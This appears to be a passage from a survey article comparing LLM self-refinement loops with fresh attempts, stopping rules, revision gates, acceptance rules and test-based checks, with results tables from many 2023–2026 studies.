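*Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) tested Self-Refine without an answer key. Accuracy fell after two rounds because the critic could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones and kept recommending changes to right ones. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that the first refinement brought most of the gain and that the best number of rounds on graduate-level science questions depended on the model's size. On open-ended tasks without a clear signal of what was wrong, extra rounds could produce superficial edits.

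In a more recent round-by-round test, *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) developed UPTURN, a method for correcting solutions to mathematics problems without written criticism. A small trained network picks a paragraph break in the solution, and the program deletes everything after it. The program then adds a user message, "Resolve this concisely," and the model finishes the solution again. A separate small network estimates whether a solution is right.

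Jeon and colleagues tried up to three rounds with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on six sets of problems, and the first round produced most of the improvement. When every new solution replaced the old one, Qwen3-4B kept improving through round three, while Qwen3-8B peaked at round two and then declined slightly, though it stayed above its round-one level. The best limit on rounds therefore differed even between two models from the same family. When a new solution replaced the old one only if a second network scored it higher, accuracy improved in round one but not after that.

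The large gain in the first round may come partly from solutions that hit the token limit. In a timing test on one of the problem sets, Qwen3-4B's solutions averaged about 7,700 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so many must have reached the limit before giving an answer. Cutting such a solution short and asking for a concise ending can fix it in one round, but a loop that starts from finished drafts can't improve them this way.

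### Revising or starting afresh

Another round of revision takes computation that could instead go to a new answer, so a fair test compares revision with fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight chances to repair failed programs using test results. This raised the share of tasks solved by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but eight fresh attempts, with no mention of the failure, scored 6.1 points higher than repair.

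Verma attributes the difference to copying. When the prompt contained the failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started over. The disadvantage of revising shrank as the first attempts improved, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it was small enough to be due to chance. Verma advises against using many more than two retries, but the first two produced only about half of the gain from eight, so that advice makes sense only if retries are expensive.

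Larger models can have the same problem. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared repairs with new programs, starting from 177 faulty programs written by three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. For each faulty program, the model made 16 repair attempts, rewriting only the lines that test results identified as most suspicious. The same model also wrote 16 new programs from the original task. Of the new programs, 10.1% passed, compared with 4.4% of the repairs. The new programs solved 40 tasks that the repairs did not, and the repairs solved three that the new programs did not.

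A repair used about 22 tokens on average, compared with 371 for a new program. But a single new program solved 10.1% of the tasks, while 16 repairs, which together used slightly fewer tokens, solved 6.8%. In nearly half of the repairs, the model reproduced the deleted lines exactly. Repair still solved fewer tasks when the model edited a wider passage. The result held for both Qwen models and Mistral Small, but not for Gemma 4, where repair did slightly better by an amount that could be chance.

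Two features of Jha's experiment limit what it implies for refinement loops. The model had to fill a gap in the program without being told what had gone wrong, so the prompt contained no criticism. The tests used to locate the suspicious lines were also stronger than those a user would normally have. Ordinary tests could locate only 44 of the 488 failures, and among those 44 the advantage of fresh attempts was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

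Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested the effect of advice separately from the effect of keeping the old program. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm and had five retries after each of 252 failures. It recovered from 68.3% of them by writing new programs without advice, and from 85.3% when the prompt added short instructions, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. When the prompt also showed the failed program and asked for an edit, recovery fell to 21.4%. The prompt added the failed program and the request for an edit together, so either could be responsible for the drop.

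The advice helped even when it did not match the failure, as instructions chosen for a different type of failure on the same task gave a recovery rate of 86.1%. But on a task that required grasping a nut by its rim, an instruction to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. Starting afresh protects the new draft from the old one's mistakes, but not from bad criticism carried into the new prompt.

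#### Results that favour revision

Arimbur compared repair with writing five fresh programs per task. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts, Qwen3 32B did equally well with both, and two stronger Llama models did better with repair. Only the fresh attempts used randomness, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than generating five fresh programs, but repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method always produced all five. For Llama 3.3 70B, the totals work out to about 475 tokens per repair-loop attempt and 280 per fresh program. If fresh generation had also stopped at the first success, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

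The strongest case for refinement comes from Bilal and colleagues, whose loops used no outside check. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B put eight solutions per problem through four rounds of reworking, self-criticism and correction, followed by a vote. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems was 25.7%, compared with 13.2% for a vote among eight unrefined solutions.

Both methods started with the same number of solutions, but refinement needed 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets were unequal, so the comparison doesn't show whether a vote among many more fresh solutions would have done as well. They argue that it would not, because extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. On one set of competition problems, two solutions contained about 1.2 distinct approaches on average, and 32 contained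 only about 2.5.

Written criticism accounted for little of the gain. On one of the larger sets, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with the plain vote, 55.6% when it revised without criticism and 58.0% with criticism.

| Experiment | What the reviser received | What was equal | Score with revision | Score with fresh attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jha, three models | Program with suspicious lines removed | 16 attempts | 4.4% | 10.1% |
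| Verma, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Failed program and test results | 8 retries | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Verma, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Failed program and test results | 8 retries | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Aphale and Singh, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Failed program and advice | 5 retries | 21.4% | 85.3% (with advice) |
| Arimbur, Llama 3.1 8B | Failed program and error message | 5 attempts | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Arimbur, Llama 3.3 70B | Failed program and error message | 5 attempts | 93.3% | 90.9% |
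| Jeon and colleagues, four reasoning models | Start of the solution and a short instruction | Up to 32 model calls | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| Bilal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Full solution and self-criticism | 8 starting solutions | 25.7% | 13.2% |

The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within each row. Jeon and colleagues' result also depends on the token limit. When they tripled it, fresh attempts caught up in average accuracy for both Qwen3 models, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from finishing solutions that had hit the limit.

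How a system chooses its final answer helps explain the disagreement. In the programming and robot experiments, a test or simulator could detect any success, so one good attempt was enough and varied attempts were useful. If each fresh attempt has a 20% chance of being right, eight independent attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time. A vote among the same eight will often fail, because a wrong answer may be more common. Without a reliable way to identify the right answer, more fresh attempts help less, and improving each solution before the vote can help more.

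### Stopping when the answer stops changing

A refinement loop can run until the edits become small instead of for a fixed number of rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes this rule. In its experiment, GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote the abstracts of research papers, making most of its edits in the first few rounds and only small ones afterward, as the text approached a form that the model preferred. Stopping at that point avoids pointless rewriting, but a drop in editing doesn't show that the text has improved.

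Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, borrowed stopping rules from control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves using feedback. After each round, their system calculates an error score, *s*ₜ, between 0 and 1. The score combines disagreement among five sampled answers, the model's stated confidence, and the model's check that each step follows from the previous one. Three measures describe how the loop behaves:

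- *Convergence*: the score changes by less than 0.05 between the last two versions.
- *Overshoot*: the score rises by more than 0.1 after a correction (*s*ₜ > *s*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1).
- *Oscillation*: the answer changes and then changes back, so that version *t* agrees with version *t* − 2 but not with version *t* − 1.

CyberCorrect stops when its revisions converge or oscillate, or after three rounds. If a revision overshoots, it goes back to the previous version. The researchers tested it with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most of them with a planted error.

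| Method | Final accuracy | Tasks that converged | Tasks with an overshoot | Tasks with an oscillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 62.1% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 81.2% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

CyberCorrect's accuracy was 73.4% with a cap of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. The drop from three rounds to four amounts to about one task. CyberCorrect made 14.7 model calls per task and Self-Refine made 3.8, so the comparison between them does not control for the number of calls.

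The 22.7% overshoot rate is the share of tasks in which the *estimated* error rose at least once. Wu and colleagues interpret it as meaning that nearly one correction in four made the output worse, but it doesn't measure that. The error score comes largely from the model under test. On a sample of 100 tasks, it agreed fairly well with human judgements of how serious the errors were (a correlation of 0.71), but it can still rise when an answer improves or fall when it gets worse. Convergence is even weaker evidence of correctness. A draft whose score goes from 0.60 to 0.58 has converged, even though the system treats any score above 0.3 as a sign of an error.

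Oscillation is easier to observe because it only requires comparing answers. It is a good reason to stop, since the model may just keep alternating in further rounds, but it can't be used to determine which of the two answers is right.

#### Stable but wrong

An answer may also stop changing because the model cannot correct it. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, right answers to multiple-choice questions stayed the same from round to round, but so did most wrong ones. Verma's near-identical retries followed programs that had failed their tests, so stopping when the code barely changed would usually have returned a faulty program.

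Waiting for an answer to stay the same for more rounds may not help. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and each has a 95% chance of staying the same in a round. Of the 20 wrong answers, ten never change and the other ten each have a 20% chance of staying the same. After one round, about 76 right and 12 wrong answers are unchanged, so 86% of the unchanged answers are right. After two rounds the figure is 87%, and after five it is back to 86%. The extra rounds filter out the unstable errors but none of the ten stable ones.

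Repeated answers can also agree before a model has finished working. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted a small reasoning model partway through its solutions and asked for its current answer several times. In 134 cases, the repeated answers agreed on something wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in 24.6% of these cases and had not yet settled on any answer in 56.7%. The rest came from the format of the question. The interruptions happened within a single solution, not between refinement rounds, but the results are a reason not to treat two matching answers as proof that the work is complete.

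Stopping based on the model's confidence has similar problems. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a controller that uses this confidence to decide when to stop. In about 5% of cases, it stopped too early because the model was confident in a wrong answer. On other problems, the confidence kept swinging between moderate values, and the loop ran for the maximum number of rounds. A loop that stops based on stability or confidence therefore still needs a limit on the number of rounds.

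## Deciding which drafts to revise and which revisions to keep

A limit on revision rounds applies equally to every draft, but a gate can exempt some drafts from revision, and an acceptance rule can reject some revisions.

A gate has to beat two simpler policies, never revising and always revising. Zhang writes the two comparisons as counts over *N* drafts:

gain over never revising = (repairs let through − damage let through) ÷ *N*

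gain over always revising = (damage blocked − repairs blocked) ÷ *N*

Suppose that revising all of 1,000 drafts would correct 100 wrong answers and spoil 20 right ones. A gate that lets through 50 of the corrections and 5 of the harmful revisions yields 45 more right answers than never revising, but 35 fewer than always revising, because it blocks 50 corrections to prevent 15 losses. Comparing the gate only with the first drafts would hide that shortfall.

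### Wrong drafts that revision won't fix

A gate that selects the drafts most likely to be wrong can choose some that the reviser can't fix, and it may skip others that are probably right but still worth checking again.

Suppose a model answers 100 obscure history questions and gets 50 right, then solves 100 arithmetic problems and gets 80 right. When it revises the history answers, it is mostly guessing again, so it corrects 5 wrong answers but makes 10 right ones wrong. When it revises the arithmetic, it catches slips, correcting 10 wrong answers and making 2 right ones wrong. A gate that selects the answers most likely to be wrong would send the history answers for revision, for a net loss of 5 correct answers, and skip the arithmetic, where revision would have gained 8.

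A gate that decides which drafts to revise would be safe if it could check them against an answer key, but in practice it has only indirect signs, such as the model's confidence. Zhang therefore trained gates to predict whether a revision would help or harm, rather than whether the draft was wrong.

### Twenty-nine models, one revision each

Zhang tested 29 openly available models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage), and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). The models answered, then reconsidered their answers without any outside information. Not every model has results on every test, which leaves 82 combinations of model and test.

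| Test | Models | Models that lost accuracy | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 1.7 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 25.6 | 12.1 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations, so it was close to an even bet overall and a poor one on BoolQ.

The extreme figures should be interpreted with care. Devstral had the largest loss on BoolQ, where its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Guessing would score higher on yes-or-no questions, so Devstral either reversed most of its answers or stopped giving them in a readable form, and Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong.

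Many of the first scores on GSM8K are also strangely low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7%, but it scored 75.0% on 500 of the problems in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B, which made the largest gain, started at 17.4%. Its revisions repaired 381 wrong answers and damaged 44 right ones, a damage rate of 19%. Some of those 381 answers may have been cut off or badly formatted, in which case the revisions fixed the presentation and not the reasoning.

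On Corr2Cause, three models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, as would happen if each gave the same answer to every question. No model scored above 85.3% before or after revision. Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% may therefore reflect a shift towards the more common answer more than better causal reasoning.

#### Five ways to ask for a revision

Zhang also gave 11 of the models five different revision instructions on BoolQ, keeping the first answers fixed. The neutral instruction was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model, mildly or strongly, to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch.

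Average accuracy on this test fell with all five instructions, so none of them made revision worthwhile on average. It fell least with the neutral instruction, and the instructions to keep the answer did no better. Stronger pressure to switch led models to correct more wrong answers but to abandon even more right ones. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, and individual models can differ from them.

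### What the trained gates gained and lost

Zhang's gates were small statistical models whose inputs came only from the first response. These inputs included the language model's confidence, the length of the response, and whether it contained a properly formatted answer. The table gives accuracy under each policy for some of the clearest cases.

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
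| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ is the best case for a gate. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, whereas using the gate raised it by 5.2. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected a wrong answer and 106 that spoiled a right one. That is a net benefit if the two count equally, but not if spoiling a right answer is three times as bad as leaving a wrong one.

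With Llama 3.1, revising produced nearly all of the improvement, and the gate added only 0.6 points. With Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated the whole 27.6-point gain from revising. A designer who knew that revision helped this model on this test would have done far better without a gate.

Zhang therefore added a step that selects one policy for each model and test: never revise, always revise, or use the gate. It selected the gate for 24 of the 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 11 of 28 on GSM8K and 15 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The selected policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The median reduction in revision tokens was 56.5% on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause.

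Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. An earlier version of the training program set each gate's cut-off using the same data used to score the gate, which inflates the score, and the surviving records do not show which version produced each result. This problem does not affect the figures for never revising and always revising. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models.

A gate can use much simpler signs. *Adaptive Test-Time Inference for Text2Cypher with Trace Budgeting and Selective Refinement* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries, and revised outputs only when the question was harder or the output was empty. This kept most of the benefit of revising everything. Of the surface features Reitich tried on GSM8K, the number of sentences worked best, and the rates predicted a loss only for problems with six or more sentences. But he chose this feature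 after comparing them all on the same problems, so the rule still needs testing on new ones.

### Tasks where revision usually helps

Stav and colleagues found an average gain from revision on every test. This is the best argument against a general rule of revising only when there is a reason to, which Zhang's results might suggest. The table gives each model's damage rate, calculated from Stav and colleagues' counts, and its change in accuracy in percentage points.

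| Model | Logical formulas (SAT) | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 6%, +30.3 | 24%, +8.6 | 35%, −1.3 | 63%, +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0%, +18.0 | 24%, +3.2 | 38%, −0.5 | 77%, +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5%, +14.1 | 7%, +11.7 | 8%, +3.8 | 63%, +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7%, +22.2 | 25%, +5.2 | 23%, +5.8 | 52%, +7.0 |
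| Gemini Pro | 0%, +3.0 | 0.5%, +1.4 | 3%, +1.1 | 27%, +1.2 |

Accuracy fell in only 2 of the 20 cells, and only slightly in both. The high damage rates on the right-hand side had little effect on accuracy because the models had few correct answers to begin with. On logical formulas, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

Stav and colleagues suggest that revision helps most when an answer is easy to check. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH by how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning the tasks require. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning). Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations, where there is little to check an answer against. A designer could use such ratings to decide which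 kinds of task should get revision, though nobody has tested this.

The main exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when it could reconsider its clues, and it changed 98.7% of them. Stav and colleagues propose treating such a high rate of change as a warning sign, but it is a weak one, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and did significantly better.

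### A threshold for revising at all

Liu and Meng apply the break-even condition before each round and run the round only if the condition predicts a gain. This requires a sample of tasks with known answers, because they can't measure the current accuracy or either rate without knowing which drafts are right.

If the rates stay constant, the proposed stopping rule is mostly useful for deciding whether to start a loop, because a loop that passes the test before the first round will normally pass it before every later round. The rule can stop a loop partway only if someone measures the rates again as they change.

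Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. In these tests, a damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that revision hurt from those it did not.

That figure does not apply to other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite damaged 25% of its right answers on the open BBEH questions and still gained 5.2 points because it started at 38% accuracy and had many errors to repair. At 95% accuracy, even a damage rate of 0.5% requires a repair rate of 9.5% to break even.

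#### Verifying first

A revision prompt can also include a kind of gate, such as Liu and Meng's requirement that the model verify its answer before revising it. Adding this requirement lowered GPT-4o mini's damage rate from 2% to 0% and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain. (A 2% damage rate can't cause a 6.2-point loss in one round, so the loss must have built up over several.) The difference is far too large to be chance. Results hardly changed for models that already did little damage.

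Since there was no damage, the entire gain of 0.2 points came from repairs, which means the model repaired almost nothing. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can prevent damage, but that better repair probably requires training. They also used the model's stated confidence to halt harmful rounds, which worked, but asking the model to state its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

Prajapati and Mohite show that a few words in the revision prompt can matter a lot. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B first solved 156 of the 164 HumanEval programming exercises (95.1%). The researchers then varied the prompt for the second call and whether a gate came before that call.

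| Gate | Second prompt | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Always write out the final function | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| None | Check, with no demand for new code | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Skip complete code | Always write out the final function | 0 | 1 | 94.5% |
| Skip complete code | Rewrite only for a specific bug | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |

Nearly all the damage came from asking a model to write out the function again. The same kind of prompt did no overall harm on GSM8K, where it fixed five answers and spoiled one, probably because a model is less likely to make a mistake when repeating a number than when rewriting a program.

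The gate skipped revision for any response with a complete block of code, which was 163 of the 164 responses. It prevented the damage by preventing nearly all revision, so it also blocked the two repairs that the milder prompt had made without the gate. An earlier gate treated phrases such as "I think" and "might be" as signs of doubt. It sent all 164 programs for revision because such phrases also appear in programmers' comments.

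### Gates that rely on the critic

In Self-Refine, the critic decides whether a draft needs revision, so its false alarms cause unnecessary revisions and its misses can leave faulty drafts unrevised. In the experiments of *ATLAS* (2026), a system for deciding how much computation to use on each question, the critic accepted the first draft on most questions, so Self-Refine usually ended after one piece of feedback. Lee and colleagues also let their models end the loop by declaring that there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". These models barely improved when they had to find their own faults.

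A separate model trained to make these decisions can do better. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with both a gate and an acceptance rule, each a trained model. The gate breaks the question into smaller ones and checks whether the draft answers them all. The acceptance rule picks between the draft and the revision. Both models have 13 billion parameters in the results below, and the language models whose answers they judge are now old.

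| Model and test | First answer | Self-refinement | Same, model picks the version | Trained gate | Trained gate and trained picker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 77.7% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA 70B, GSM8K | 59.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 73.6% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA 70B, StrategyQA | 74.5% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

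The trained gate accounted for most of the improvement, and the trained picker added at most 1.1 points. Training the gate required thousands of drafts on the same kind of question, already marked right or wrong. A designer may not have such drafts for a new task.

### Keeping the version the critic prefers

An acceptance rule can keep the original draft when a revision is worse, but only if someone or something detects that it is worse. In the invented median example, the critic would choose the broken revision because it matches the textbook formula.

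The arithmetic makes the condition precise. Let *a* be the share of repairs that the rule accepts and *d* the share of damaging revisions that it accepts. The repair rate becomes *ac* and the damage rate becomes *d*γ, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*ac* − *pd*γ

If the rule accepts repairs and damage equally often (*a* = *d*), it multiplies the original change by *a*. This makes the round's effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is helpful or harmful. The rule protects against harmful rounds only by accepting repairs more often than damage.

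The hypothetical critic from earlier repairs 30% of wrong drafts and damages 5% of right ones. If 90% of drafts are right, accepting all its revisions lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A rule that accepts 90% of revisions regardless of quality only reduces that loss to 1.35 points, but one that accepts 90% of the repairs and 20% of the harmful revisions raises accuracy by 1.8 points. A critic that has misclassified a correct draft as wrong is unlikely to be that selective, and self-bias also raises its scores for polished rewrites.

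Self-selection helped in all four of Shridhar and colleagues' comparisons, but in three of them it added 0.6 points or less. In the fourth, ChatGPT's accuracy on StrategyQA had fallen after revision, and self-selection raised it from 70.5% to 74.9%. The models received relevant facts from the data set when they revised StrategyQA answers, so this comparison did not test a model working alone.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. One model rewrites an answer, judges whether the new version is better, and stops when it prefers the old one. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those produced by rewriting without this judging step 74% of the time. This supports using the rule to stop pointless rewriting of conversational answers. It is weaker evidence that the rule catches errors, because GPT-4 can share the judge's bias towards polished writing.

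#### The order of the two versions

A model's choice can also depend on which version it reads first, which can make its judgement look better than it is. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had given to each of 200 problems. With the original answer listed first, Qwen kept it 79% of the time and replaced 1.7% of the correct originals with wrong answers. When Reitich shuffled the same answers, Qwen still chose whichever came first 67.5% of the time, but it kept the original 28% of the time and replaced 8.4% of the correct ones with wrong answers.

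The repair rate also rose, from 25.5% to 34.9%, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of only five answers. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from listing the draft first, which makes a judge more likely to keep it, whether it is right or wrong.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found a similar effect when models rewrote their own instructions and a judge compared answers from before and after the rewrite. The position of an answer often affected the judge's choice more than its content did. A simple precaution is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep the draft unless the revision wins both times.

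### Comparing with more than the last version

Some problems with acceptance rules remain even with better scoring. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) studied loops that revise a model's general instructions. A program scores the model's answers, and a revision replaces the current version if its average score is higher. They had Qwen3-4B revise its own instructions for six kinds of short mathematics problem.

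Chance alone can make a revision look better. When the instructions were already good, 54 of the 120 revisions that the rule accepted brought no real gain, and in 7 of 10 runs true average accuracy fell by more than 2 points at some stage. Requiring an improvement of at least one standard error prevented such falls in all 10 runs and gave about the same overall gain. Small test sets make this worse. With ten problems of each kind, the loop's measured gain was 5 to 7 points higher than its true gain.

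Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on one kind of problem falls. In 13 of 30 runs where only the average was checked, accuracy on one kind of problem fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage. None of these losses was still visible at the end of the run, so testing only the final version would have missed them.

Even when each kind of problem is checked separately, small losses can add up if each revision is compared only with the previous version. A rule that allows a drop of 5 points per round can allow a loss of 50 points over ten rounds. Hamm and Zhang recommend comparing with the starting version, or with the best level reached so far. In simulations where improvements to one skill often hurt another, some skill fell by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs when revisions were compared with the previous version, but in under 1% of runs with a fixed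 comparison. Improvement was slower with the stricter rules because they rejected more revisions.

The same idea applies to a single draft that has to meet several requirements. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a loop that translates mathematics into a formal language. A new version replaces the old one if it passes every check, gets further with the proof checker, or fixes at least one faulty part without breaking another.

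Hamm and Zhang's guarantees require a score for each version. A judge that only picks the better of two versions can prefer B to A, C to B and then A to C, so a loop that always keeps the preferred version might never settle. Scores from a language model avoid this cycle, but the guarantees don't hold if the bias in those scores is unknown.

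## Checking revisions with tests, tools and other outside evidence

An outside check can replace the model's own judgement of which version is better. In the invented median example, running both functions on [1, 3, 5, 7] shows that the original is better, because it returns the correct median, 4, while the revision returns 6.

A test can serve three purposes in a refinement loop. Before revision, the loop can use it to identify passing drafts and leave them alone. If a draft fails, the result ("returned 6, expected 4") gives the reviser a real failure to fix. After revision, the loop can use the test to reject a new version that fails where the old one passed.

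The extreme case is an answer key, which removed all damage in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Real checks make mistakes, but a loop can tolerate some of them. Suppose a set of tests wrongly fails 2% of correct programs and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones. As in the earlier hypothetical loop, the reviser fixes half of the flagged incorrect drafts and ruins a quarter of the flagged correct ones. Even if the tests accept every ruined program, the loop damages only 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% of correct drafts. It repairs 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.98 = 44% of incorrect drafts, where 0.98 is the chance that the tests accept a correct revision. Starting from 90% accuracy, one round gains about 4 points, whereas a round with the hypothetical critic lost 1.5 points.

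### What different checks can detect

The broken median function is valid Python, so it would pass a syntax check. A test on [1, 3, 5, 7] would catch the bug, but a test on [5, 5, 5, 5] would not, because the correct and broken versions both return 5. Retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, might find the same formula that caused the mistake.

A proof checker could verify a function for every even-length list instead of a few examples. But it checks the function against a formal definition of the median, and if that definition repeats the counting error, the checker could accept the broken version.

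| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler or syntax checker | Code that breaks the language's rules | Code that runs but computes the wrong thing |
| Tests | Wrong results on the inputs tried | Errors on other inputs, and properties that no test measures |
| Retrieval | Claims that conflict with a document | Errors in the document, and facts that do not apply to the case |
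| Proof checker | Any step that does not follow from the formal rules | A formal statement that differs from what the user meant |
| Security scanner | Known patterns of insecure code | Missing protection that matches no known pattern |

A check that detects less can still give more useful feedback, as Arimbur's repair rates for undefined names and wrong results showed.

Tests can also fail a correct program. In Python, the median function returns 0.15000000000000002 for the list [0.1, 0.2] because of the way computers store decimals, so a test that checks for exactly 0.15 fails. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a safeguard for sets of tests built from past bug fixes. Each set must fail on the program before the fix and pass after it. This safeguard requires a known fix, which a developer still repairing a program does not have.

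A program can pass its visible tests and still fail elsewhere. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could pass every visible test, each of which covered a single feature, but they scored lower on hidden tests that combined the same features. For a database program, the visible tests might check filtering, joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test might use all three in one query.

### Execution results compared with self-criticism

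*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (posted August 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It tested Self-Refine against Self-Debug, in which the model revises its program using the results of running it. The paper tested seven models on three sets of Python problems, for 21 combinations. Both methods started from the same first program, so differences between first drafts could not affect the comparison.

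| Method | Combinations that improved | Unchanged | Combinations that got worse | Largest change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 |

Self-Debug rarely damaged a correct program, while Self-Refine often damaged more programs than it repaired. The losses under Self-Refine agree with those in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*. Self-Refine also used more tokens. Execution results helped only when they revealed a failure that the model then fixed, so they added little when nearly all the first programs were right.

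#### Which part of the feedback helps

A repair prompt usually contains the failed program, the test results and an instruction to try again, so a gain could come from any of them. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the effects of these parts using three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 combinations of model and task in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. For each combination, the model had four more attempts under each type of prompt. A program counted as a success only if it passed both the public tests and a second set that never appeared in the prompt.

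| What the prompt contained besides the task | Tasks solved, out of 290 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice in the same format as test results | 11 |
| Failed program and real test results | 26 |

(The 8 and the 11 are calculated from the differences İşcan reports.) Showing models the failed program made their results worse, as in Verma's experiments, where models copied the program they were supposed to repair. Adding real test results offset that harm, while generic text in the same format mostly did not. But the failed program and real test results together did no better than starting afresh. In a small separate sample, generic text did better than real results, so the comparison needs repeating. Larger models may also make better use of the failed program.

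### Right programs that later rounds lose

A revision loop that runs tests can still replace a correct program with a faulty one if it does not use the test results to decide which version to keep. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured this on 30 short Python functions, each starting from a faulty version. Qwen2.5-7B revised each function three times and had to keep revising even after the function passed its tests. The researchers varied the report that the model received before each revision and repeated every condition five times, for 900 runs. They counted a program as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two further sets of tests that the model never saw.

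| Report before each revision | Correct after revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current program's detailed results | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Current program's pass or fail | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| An earlier version's detailed results | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| No results | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

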